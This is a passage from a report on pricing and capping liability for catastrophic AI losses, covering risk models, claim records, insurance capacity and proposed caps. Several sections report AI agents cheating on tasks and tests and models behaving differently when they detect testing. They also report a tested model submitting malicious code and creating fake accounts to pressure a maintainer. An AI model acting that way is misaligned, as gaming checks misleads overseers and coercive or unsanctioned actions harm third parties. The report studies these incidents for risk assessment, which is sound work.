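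Giving a range is more honest than giving a precise probability without evidence, but multiplying a range of probabilities by a range of damages produces an even wider range. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of an accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the damage between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected annual loss is then between $1 million and $100 million. An insurer could use that range to decide whether to offer cover, but it would need another basis for setting the price.

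The tests that feed into the method also put only a lower limit on what a model can do, whereas someone estimating the worst case needs an upper limit. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but that failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. The testers may not have asked in the right way.

### A cyber model from inputs to output

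AI risk modelling is most advanced for cyberattacks, where the usual steps are known and there is some record of the damage. SaferAI, a nonprofit, published a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

The modellers first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario, they estimate the harm without AI from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, from gaining entry to stealing or destroying data.

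The modellers then estimate how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which measure how well AI models solve hacking exercises and find or exploit real software flaws. Experts judge how much an attacker would gain from a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Because this takes experts a lot of time, the modellers also collect estimates of the same quantities from language models and compare them with the experts' estimates.

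Finally, a Bayesian network links all the factors. This is a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The main output is the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI.

Some invented figures show how the calculation works:

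| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 | × 1.6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $6 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $360 million | × 3.6 |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total is 3.6 times as high, because the increases multiply.

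The steps within an attack can matter even more. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each of four steps 80% of the time but at the fifth only 5% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05, or about 2%. If AI raises one of the easy steps from 80% to 95%, the overall chance rises by less than a fifth. If it raises the hard step from 5% to 20%, the overall chance quadruples. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) suggests that navigating a large codebase might be such a bottleneck. A developer who knew that could test for that skill and put safeguards around it.

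This resembles WASH-1400's accident sequences, except that most of the estimated changes due to AI come from judgment instead of failure records. The cyber model also needs an estimate of how many people will attack and how often, which WASH-1400's team couldn't make for sabotage.

Errors in the four factors multiply, just as the increases do. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of two and the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four were too low by a factor of two for the same reason, the total would be too low by a factor of 16. This could plausibly happen if experts underestimate how fast AI will improve, as most forecasters did over the period Todd scored. Asking language models for a second opinion may not help much, because they learned from the same literature as the experts.

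Setting a cap requires the probability of each size of loss, and an expected harm, even an accurate one, gives only the average. The $360 million in the example comes from 60 attacks a year at $6 million each, but a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a single $360 billion attack would give the same average. Under a $500 million cap, insurers would pay for all of the small attacks. For the large one, they would expect to pay only $500,000 a year, and nearly all of its cost would fall on the victims. The model's random draws could in principle provide the probability of each size of loss, but the largest losses depend on the most extreme values in the experts' ranges, which have the least evidence behind them.

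*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for the more limited task of deciding when a risk has become too high to accept. A model can help with that decision without putting a price on the risk.

### Counting misbehaviour

One input to these estimates, the rate at which AI agents cheat on tasks, comes from counting. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes this rate across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

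This appears to be much better data than WASH-1400's team had for many components. Testers can run a model thousands of times in a week, whereas a few hundred reactor-years had produced only a handful of some types of failure. The differences between models are also far too large to be due to chance. An insurer with no other data could reasonably charge more to cover an agent that cheats in half of its runs than one that cheats in fewer than 1 in 100, just as the nuclear pools charged more for some types of reactor.

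Getting from there to an expected loss takes several more numbers:

**Expected annual loss = tasks per year × cheating rate × chance that a cheat causes a loss × average loss**

Suppose that companies give an agent a billion tasks a year and that it cheats in 0.8% of them, or 8 million times. If one cheat in a million causes a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $8 million a year. If only one in a billion does, it is $8,000. Gray Swan's tests don't measure how often cheating causes a loss, and that rate probably varies enormously between tasks. An agent that fakes the result of a software test might waste an afternoon's work at one company and disable a hospital's records at another.

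At Surry, the event tree traced how a pump failure could lead to a melted core. Nobody has a comparable analysis of what follows when an AI agent cheats, and a very large loss may not even start with the kind of cheating that testers count.

A rate from testing may also not hold in real use, because a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when tested. Wisakanto and colleagues note that capable models can increasingly detect testing and adapt to it. The count depends on the detection tool too. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of agents cheating on benchmarks and cautioned that its figures show what its tool found and aren't an absolute measure of any model's behaviour. The rates also change quickly. Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a developer's record with one model is a poor guide to its others.

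Cheating also affects the benchmark scores used as inputs to the cyber model. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all of its capability tests. An AI that exploits a flaw in a test can get a score that overstates its skill. Scores can also be too low if testers fail to bring out the AI's full ability. The modellers would have to correct for both errors, and they don't know the size of either.

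### The case for rough models

People who build these models accept most of this, but *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* argues that the work is useful before the numbers are reliable. Dividing a threat into steps shows which step matters most, as in the example with one hard step. It also gives research groups a common structure, so one group can replace another's guess with a measurement. The modellers expect to rely less on experts' judgment as measurements accumulate, and they point out that the NRC itself uses expert elicitation for nuclear plants.

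Wisakanto and colleagues add that developers and governments are already making decisions about AI risk, usually on assumptions that nobody has written down. Writing an assumption down lets others show that it is wrong. A critic can dispute the estimate that 3% of attacks will succeed, but has much less to dispute if a developer says only that the risk is acceptable.

Shendruk objects that a number gives a guess more authority than it deserves. Some of the experts Brookhaven consulted in 1957 refused to give probabilities for that reason. But the NRC kept using WASH-1400's method even after it stopped relying on the study's overall estimate, and AI modellers can likewise argue that their methods are useful even if their overall estimates are unreliable. This is a good defence of models that developers use to choose safeguards, but a weaker one of models that insurers would use to set premiums,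 because a premium depends on the overall estimate.

A rough estimate can also be enough when a decision has a clear threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks what probability of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for the faster economic growth AI might bring. Lawmakers setting a cap could similarly start by deciding how much expected loss above it the public should bear. If they would accept $1 billion a year, an estimate of $1 million to $100 million would be precise enough, because the whole range is below that limit. The forecasts from LEAP and from Saeri and colleagues would not be precise enough, because they imply anything from $18 million to $4.7 billion a year for a $100 billion fund.

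## AI loss records and the insurance available today

Insurers pricing a new risk prefer to start from past claims rather than forecasts. AI has begun to produce claims over matters such as copyright, false statements and fraud. These can help an insurer predict next year's copyright suits, but they are of very little use for estimating how often AI might cause a $10 billion accident.

### Lawsuits, settlements and claims

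Lawsuits are the easiest AI losses to count because they are public. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year of that period. These figures come from Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about lawsuits. The forum post *AI Insurance Problem* puts the total number of these lawsuits at more than 700.

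To set a price, an insurer needs to know the number of claims relative to how much people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If spending quadrupled while lawsuits rose to 2.4 times their earlier level, lawsuits per dollar fell by about 40%. Harm per dollar may not have fallen, because people often sue years after they are harmed, and suits over the use of AI in 2025 may still be coming.

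The amount sought in a lawsuit also isn't a loss until somebody pays it. AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure* includes, among the cases that worry insurers, a suit seeking $110 million over a false allegation by Google's AI. Anthropic has agreed to pay far more, $1.5 billion, in a settlement with authors, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully cover it. The authors sued over the pirated books that Anthropic had allegedly used for training, not over anything its models did afterwards, so the settlement is no guide to the cost of an AI accident.

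Incident counts cover more kinds of harm. EconoFact (2026) charts reported AI incidents since 2016 in seven categories. But these counts give a wrongful death the same weight as an incorrect refund, and they can rise because people report more incidents, even if AI causes no more harm.

Insurers' payments would be the best data on AI losses, but insurers mostly can't identify which payments involved AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. It also cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning it comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI. If a doctor relies on a faulty AI diagnosis, the insurer may pay the claim and record it as ordinary malpractice.

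### From small claims to large ones

Even a complete record of small claims would leave the frequency of large ones very uncertain. Actuaries often describe large claims with a curve called a Pareto distribution. For claims above $1 million, it gives:

**P(claim exceeds x) = ($1 million / x)^a**

The larger the number a, the faster big claims become rare. Two plausible values give:

| Size of claim | Share of claims above it if a = 1 | Share if a = 1.5 |
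|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Suppose an insurer has records of 30 AI claims above $1 million. It would expect three of them to exceed $10 million on the first curve and one on the second. If it finds two, it has no good way to choose between the curves, yet $10 billion claims are 100 times as common on the first curve as on the second.

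A few hundred more claims would narrow the estimate of a, but only for claims of the sizes the insurer has seen. The curve may not hold for larger ones, because a catastrophe may have different causes. For example, a chatbot inventing a refund policy has little in common with a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Nuclear insurers had the same problem. Three Mile Island cost them more than 600 times as much as all the liability claims from the pools' first decade, and nothing in those claims suggested that a loss like it was coming.

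Insurers can estimate risk better when failures are small and frequent. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research group, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re bases the price of its AI performance cover on a model's error rate. Suppose a mortgage-screening tool makes errors in 2% of test cases, and a policy pays out if the error rate exceeds 3% over 100,000 real applications. The insurer expects 2,000 errors, and if errors are independent, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 90. The total would almost never reach 3,000 unless the real applications differed from the test cases. So even for these failures, most of the price depends on judging whether the test was realistic.

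### Near misses in 2026

Some of the most informative AI incidents of 2026 cost almost nothing. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no harm resulted. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, which Fortune covered, a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the police system marked it as spam.

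None of these would add much to a record of insured losses. But an analyst can treat them as near misses, as NRC researchers did in 1982 when they estimated how close each unusual event at a reactor had come to severe core damage. The calculation is:

**Expected catastrophes per year = near misses per year × average chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe**

Suppose there are 20 such incidents a year. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, we should expect a catastrophe every 50 years, or every 50,000 years if the chance were 1 in a million. The NRC's researchers had models of the plants to help them estimate this chance, but no one has a comparable model of how malicious code in one software project might lead to a billion-dollar loss.

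The number of near misses is also uncertain. Plant owners had to report unusual events to the NRC, but the 2026 cases became known because two organisations investigated their own tests and published the results. Other developers may have had similar incidents without noticing. AISI's test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off and its internet access on, so an insurer shouldn't expect the same rate of attacks when ordinary customers use the model.

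An actuary could still learn which precautions failed. The test affected strangers because it had live internet access, which Anthropic has since suspended for all its internal evaluations. The police complained that detecting and reporting the false tip took two months. Even without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, an insurer could charge less to a developer that isolates its tests and checks its logs daily.

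Researchers can replay an AI near miss many times, whereas nobody could rerun Three Mile Island to see how often the operators would misread the situation. AISI replayed its scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse outside a test.

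### The Berliner criteria

Insurers often judge whether they can cover a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025:

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic checks, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
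| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | One failure could disrupt services across many industries |
| Average loss | Moderate losses | Fines and misinformation could make typical losses large |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | There is little history, and uses differ widely |
| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify how a business manages its AI |
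| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Charges for uncertainty may be too high for small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits that satisfy customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Clear law | Rules on copyright and liability are still changing |

The Geneva Association's summary identifies three criteria as the main problems: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS cites this assessment but replaces average loss with loss frequency. CSIS also counts five other criteria under strain in one place and six in another.

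The two criteria, loss frequency and average loss size, need different remedies. The Geneva Association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to estimate within a few years, so better records should solve the frequency problem for ordinary claims. More records won't reduce the average loss, however, and catastrophes are also too rare to meet the frequency criterion.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings inherently subjective. They concern businesses that use generative AI and risks such as copyright infringement and medical misdiagnosis. A frontier developer's catastrophic liability would presumably rate worse on most of the actuarial criteria.

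But a risk can fail some of the criteria and still be insurable. Reactors in 1957 would have failed on loss frequency and maximum possible loss, and insurers covered them anyway. The policy limit capped what insurers could lose, and inspecting plants gave them some of the information they lacked.

Inspection is harder with AI, and CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure. Insurers often can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safeguards exist. The customers most eager for cover may be the riskiest. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, those that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for insurance than others.

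### One failure at thousands of customers

A policy limit caps what an insurer can lose on one customer, but one AI failure could affect thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of AI deployments.

An invented example shows why this matters so much for the price. An insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost never get more than about 130 claims in a year, so it needs around $30 million of capital beyond the expected loss. Now suppose all the businesses use the same model and lose money only if it fails, which has a 1% chance each year. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer will have no claims in most years and $10 billion of claims in a year when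 the model fails.

| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a very bad year | $130 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Risk load at an 8% return on capital | $2.4 million | about $790 million |

Real portfolios fall somewhere in between, because businesses use several models for different tasks and a fault may affect only some of them. But an insurer that doesn't know where its portfolio falls can't calculate the risk load. AllMind AI cites the broker Aon's view that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not thousands of losses at once.

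Attackers can produce the same pattern without a fault in a shared model. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the law* describes an AI agent that broke in through an unchanged password and a flaw that already had a fix. Many other systems have the same weaknesses, and repeating the attack costs little more than running the agent. The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine treats recent failures at Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as near misses of this kind and suggests that actuaries revisit how often they expect such events.

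A single AI failure could also trigger several of a business's policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds silent exposure in cyber, professional liability, directors' liability, employment, crime and media policies. Nuclear insurers dealt with a version of this problem through their 1958 exclusions. It also helped that an accident at one reactor was unlikely to cause another at a different site.

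### Exclusions and what they leave

Insurers are now preparing to exclude AI in a similar way. *AI Insurance Problem* reports that standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies have been available since 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April.

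Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they get approved. AIG requested some, but Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company has "no plans to implement them at this time". CSIS therefore expects the exclusions' effect to appear at the next round of renewals.

Insurers had already created pools to cover nuclear risk separately when they introduced the nuclear exclusions of 1958, but they have started excluding AI risk while separate cover for it is still small. According to CSIS, the highest limits on specialist AI policies are $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a business whose chatbot misquotes prices, but it would cover little of what the company that made the underlying model could owe.

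### How much cover developers have

OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers up to roughly $300 million, according to CSIS. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* adds that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund. A captive sets money aside for claims, but it doesn't spread the risk to anyone else, and one large claim could use up all of that money.

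Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026), and it questioned insurers' expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

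These statements are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later accuse them of hiding anything. They do show that Anthropic, a leading developer, doesn't expect ordinary insurance to pay for a catastrophe. Nuclear companies told Congress much the same in 1956, when they wanted protection from liability. Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate than they did, because it was warning investors, who might pay less for its shares as a result.

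The developers' cover looks large beside the first nuclear policies until one adjusts for inflation:

| Cover | Limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pools, 1957 | $60 million, or roughly $700 million today | Claims from the public over one plant |
| Nuclear insurance, 2025 | $500 million | Claims from the public over one site |
| OpenAI, reported | about $300 million | Claims against the whole company |
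| Specialist AI policies | $25 million to $50 million | AI losses at one customer |

A nuclear policy reserves its limit for radiation claims from one plant, while a developer's insurance may have to pay for many kinds of lawsuits. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times OpenAI's reported cover, so a settlement that size would leave OpenAI with no insurance for an accident. The nuclear policy was also only the first of several layers, whereas a developer has only its own money to pay claims above its insurance limit.

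For now, an AI developer may have a lot of its own money to pay damages. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But it puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, so much of the cash may be gone by the time a court awards damages.

Developers also limit some of their liability by contract. *AI Insurance Problem* claims that every major AI vendor caps what it owes a business customer at 12 months of fees. That cap is based on the customer's bill, not on how much harm the model could do. But a contract can't limit claims from third parties, and Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped promises to cover certain claims.

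### The case that the fears are exaggerated

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies cover much of this liability without mentioning AI. They expect insurers to add policies that expressly cover it, as happened with cyber insurance, which also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want courts and lawmakers to consider each kind of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind doesn't cast doubt on the rest.

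Cyber insurance is a good precedent for AI insurance. The Geneva Association says the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, were narrow and had very low limits. Insurers lost heavily in the 2010s because they had little history to price from, according to Semafor, then raised premiums, narrowed cover and built better models. Some insurers are taking the first steps with AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask customers how they manage their AI.

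Abraham and Sharkey find silent cover reassuring, but Trout and colleagues consider it a danger because insurers haven't charged for it. Both can be right, since a policy that doesn't exclude AI pays today's victims even if the insurer underpriced it. But insurers that discover they have underpriced a risk tend to correct the mistake at the next renewal, which is the purpose of the new exclusions. The specialist market would have to grow quickly to replace whatever cover those exclusions remove. Trout and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because their lead author works for a company that insures AI.

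The strongest evidence against the cyber precedent is how fast AI changes. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a claim from two years ago involved agents that could handle tasks only 1/64 as long as today's, so old claims quickly become less useful for pricing. Trout and colleagues would rely more on tests of current models. They think developers and businesses could buy billions in cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

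AI is also making the older cyber insurance market less stable. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) argues that cyber insurance depends on attacks being fairly rare, and that models such as Claude Mythos are weakening that assumption. If so, cyber insurers may need to re-estimate the risks they cover.

None of this is much evidence about catastrophes. The $16.6 billion is the size of the whole cyber market, not the amount insurers would pay after one event. If it represents yearly premiums, a $100 billion loss would use up about six years of them, before any other claims or expenses. A market can grow by selling many small policies without any insurer agreeing to cover a loss on that scale. The nuclear insurance market has existed for almost 70 years, and its limit for one site is still only $500 million.

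Even optimists about AI insurance treat the largest risks separately. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, because they consider that risk uninsurable for now. They expect society-wide disasters to need special institutions and government support. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) also doubts that an insurer specialising in developers' catastrophic risks will appear unless governments intervene.

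Abraham and Sharkey could accept this and keep their main claim. If lawmakers should consider each kind of AI liability separately, they can leave copyright, misdiagnosis and faulty chatbots to ordinary insurers and treat catastrophic liability as its own category. The growth of cyber insurance gives reason for optimism about the first group, but it doesn't tell us how to price catastrophic coverage or where to set a cap.

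## Proposed AI caps and what their figures rest on

Researchers who want to adapt the Price-Anderson Act to AI have published very few dollar figures. The ones people cite are based on what developers could pay, what insurers could cover, or what other kinds of disaster have cost, rather than on estimates of AI losses.

### A cap of $200 billion

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a close copy of the nuclear scheme. Frontier developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the size of the loss, the technical failure, the threat (a biological weapon, for example) or the target. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault, but they could sue only the developer, whose liability would be capped. Developers would have to carry insurance for these events.

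Trout recommends setting the cap well above what a developer could probably pay, but doesn't give an exact figure. He adds that a cap "much greater than e.g. $200B" would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. The $200 billion figure is therefore a rough guess at the point where raising the cap stops improving safety, not an estimate of the damage from an AI accident.

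An invented example shows what the guess depends on. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, and the damage would exceed any cap under discussion. If the developer and its insurer could really pay the full cap, the most the measure is worth to them is the cap divided by 1,000:

| Cap | Most the developer would pay for the measure each year |
|---|---|
| $500 million | $500,000 |
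| $20 billion | $20 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion |

Raising the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion changes the decision only if the measure costs between $200 million and $1 billion a year. Trout expects this to matter little, because he thinks safety spending on rare, extreme risks is "likely inelastic". He may be right about testing and monitoring, although he doesn't list specific measures or their prices. But postponing a powerful model for several months might cost more than $200 million and greatly reduce the risk. Under Trout's argument, the delay would count as a lower level of activity, which he treats as a drawback but someone more worried about catastrophe might want.

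The advice to set the cap well above a developer's means also implies that the cap must change as developers' finances change. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so $200 billion may no longer be far above what a leading developer could pay, at least until Anthropic spends that money on computing power.

Insurance is a tighter constraint. At the nuclear pools' 1957 minimum premium of $1,000 per $1 million of cover, $200 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If insurers had to hold the full $200 billion as capital and wanted an 8% return, the risk load alone would be $16 billion a year. No insurer offers close to that much cover for AI today. Lawmakers would have to require much less insurance than the cap and base the requirement on what insurers would sell, as Congress did in 1957.

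### Figures borrowed from nuclear power

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, which would sit above roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. It attributes both figures to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues.

In the text of that report, however, the $500 million is the first layer of nuclear insurance, and the layer that reactor owners pay for is about $13 billion. The phrase "low tens of billions" comes from a different passage about how large a catastrophe private insurers could absorb under strain. Trout and colleagues also diagram a possible AI scheme, but they call it hypothetical and its proportions illustrative. CSIS seems to have combined a nuclear figure with a judgment about insurers' capacity. It adds that the precise figures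 matter less than putting industry money at risk before public money.

The $500 million is therefore the amount insurers will risk on one nuclear site. AI developers might be able to get that much cover, since OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, but the figure is unrelated to the harm an AI model could do.

It is easier to check whether developers could fund the second layer. Owners of the 95 nuclear reactors fund theirs by paying up to $158 million per reactor. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its current cash, but a poorer developer might not be able to. Developers would also owe the money just after an AI disaster, which Trout and colleagues warn could cause a stock market crash and tighter credit. Reactor owners, by contrast, can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at someone else's plant.

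The government's layer has no figure. For large reactors, the Act no longer promises any particular sum above the industry's layer, and Congress would have to vote the money. Trout and colleagues nevertheless describe the government as covering the third layer of the nuclear scheme, and CSIS describes it as standing behind the other two. A firm federal commitment for AI would go further than present nuclear law, and Congress would have to choose its size. Trout and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that losses above $50 billion are almost impossible to insure privately. Congress could use it to decide roughly where a public layer might start, but not where it should end.

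Other figures come from past disasters. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, cites estimates of $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses of life and property from the attacks of September 2001 at about $56 billion in today's money. These figures show how much damage a flood or a virus can do, whatever causes it. The largest is nearly 300 times the smallest, so a lawmaker could use them to justify almost any cap.

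The Lawfare article avoids having to choose one. It proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt developer couldn't pay, so victims could draw on the whole industry's assets. It argues that developers would then monitor each other, since each would be paying for the others' mistakes.

Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), a Georgia State law review article, proposes a government-backed scheme similar to the Price-Anderson Act and develops a pricing model for it. The article's abstract gives no cap or loss estimate, and states that AI damages "evade traditional principles of risk pricing". Its examples are medical risk tools and self-driving vehicles. Accidents involving these could become common enough for insurers to set prices from claims, but those claims wouldn't help much in pricing a $10 billion catastrophe.

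### Asking insurers to cost an imaginary disaster

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter wants to estimate losses before any happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle is that analysts haven't imagined many of the possible disasters, which they must do before they can assign probabilities. People tend to infer future risks only from past experience. The paper proposes writing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically.

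Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, base a practical version on the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which shares insurers' losses from large attacks. Each year the Treasury runs what it calls a data call:

1. Officials write a detailed scenario. In the 2026 one, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The officials specify the coordinates of the crash, the buildings affected and how long the cloud service is down (up to 168 hours).
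2. Insurers estimate what the scenario would cost. All but the smallest in the relevant lines must take part, and at least 90% respond.
3. They divide the total into six categories, which separate what they would pay themselves from what the government would pay.
4. A contractor combines the answers and sends the Treasury anonymized totals.

The estimate for one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants that releases a large amount of radioactive material, was more than $240 billion. That is about 15 times the current U.S. nuclear liability cap, although the cap applies to a single accident and the scenario involved more than one plant. The program also costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

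A version for AI might have insurers estimate what they would pay if a faulty model update shut down hospital records across the country for a week. Their estimates would be much better evidence for sizing a cap than a comparison with Katrina, because insurers know what they have promised to pay and are used to estimating claims.

Estimating the cost of a scenario doesn't establish how likely it is. If a disaster would cost $240 billion, the expected loss is $2.4 billion a year at a yearly chance of 1 in 100, and $2.4 million at 1 in 100,000. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would reduce attention to the least plausible catastrophes. It might, if officials dropped scenarios that insurers found absurd, but the exercise Carpenter and colleagues describe estimates an event's cost, not its likelihood. Congress had the same kind of information in 1957, when WASH-740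 described a $7 billion accident without a reliable probability, and it left the cap unchanged.

Two further problems affect AI more than terrorism. Insurers are best at estimating claims on their own policies, and many are preparing to exclude AI from them. If a scenario would cost insurers $60 billion under today's policies and they excluded half of those claims, their estimate might fall to $30 billion, though the disaster would be just as bad. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the damage a court would make the developer pay, which is the part a liability cap limits.

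Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be much larger than the Treasury's scenarios and could trigger one another. They reply that people can't know which scenarios are workable until they try, and that many would involve familiar damage, such as a power cut or an epidemic, whatever role AI played. They also value the exercise because it can help prevent harm. Someone who has worked out how a failed update would shut down hospitals may find a way to keep the records available, even if the cost estimate is poor.

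### Inferring a probability from a bond price

In principle, a market could supply the missing frequency estimate. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for damage, and the investors lose that amount.

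The coupon has two parts:

**Coupon = expected annual loss + (risk multiple × expected annual loss)**

Investors charge for uncertainty through the risk multiple, as insurers do through a risk load. Reti and Weil report multiples of roughly 2 to 5 on past catastrophe bonds, with higher multiples for new or poorly modelled risks. For AI they assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund per year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%.

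Reti and Weil then estimate the possible size of the market. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. They consider $10 million plausible because leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. So the size of the fund is based on what developers might be willing to pay, and the 2% is an assumption. They call the fund a starting point, and think it could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence.

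Once the bonds traded, an analyst could try to work backwards from the coupon to the probability of a payout. Suppose investors accepted 12% and any catastrophe would use up the whole fund:

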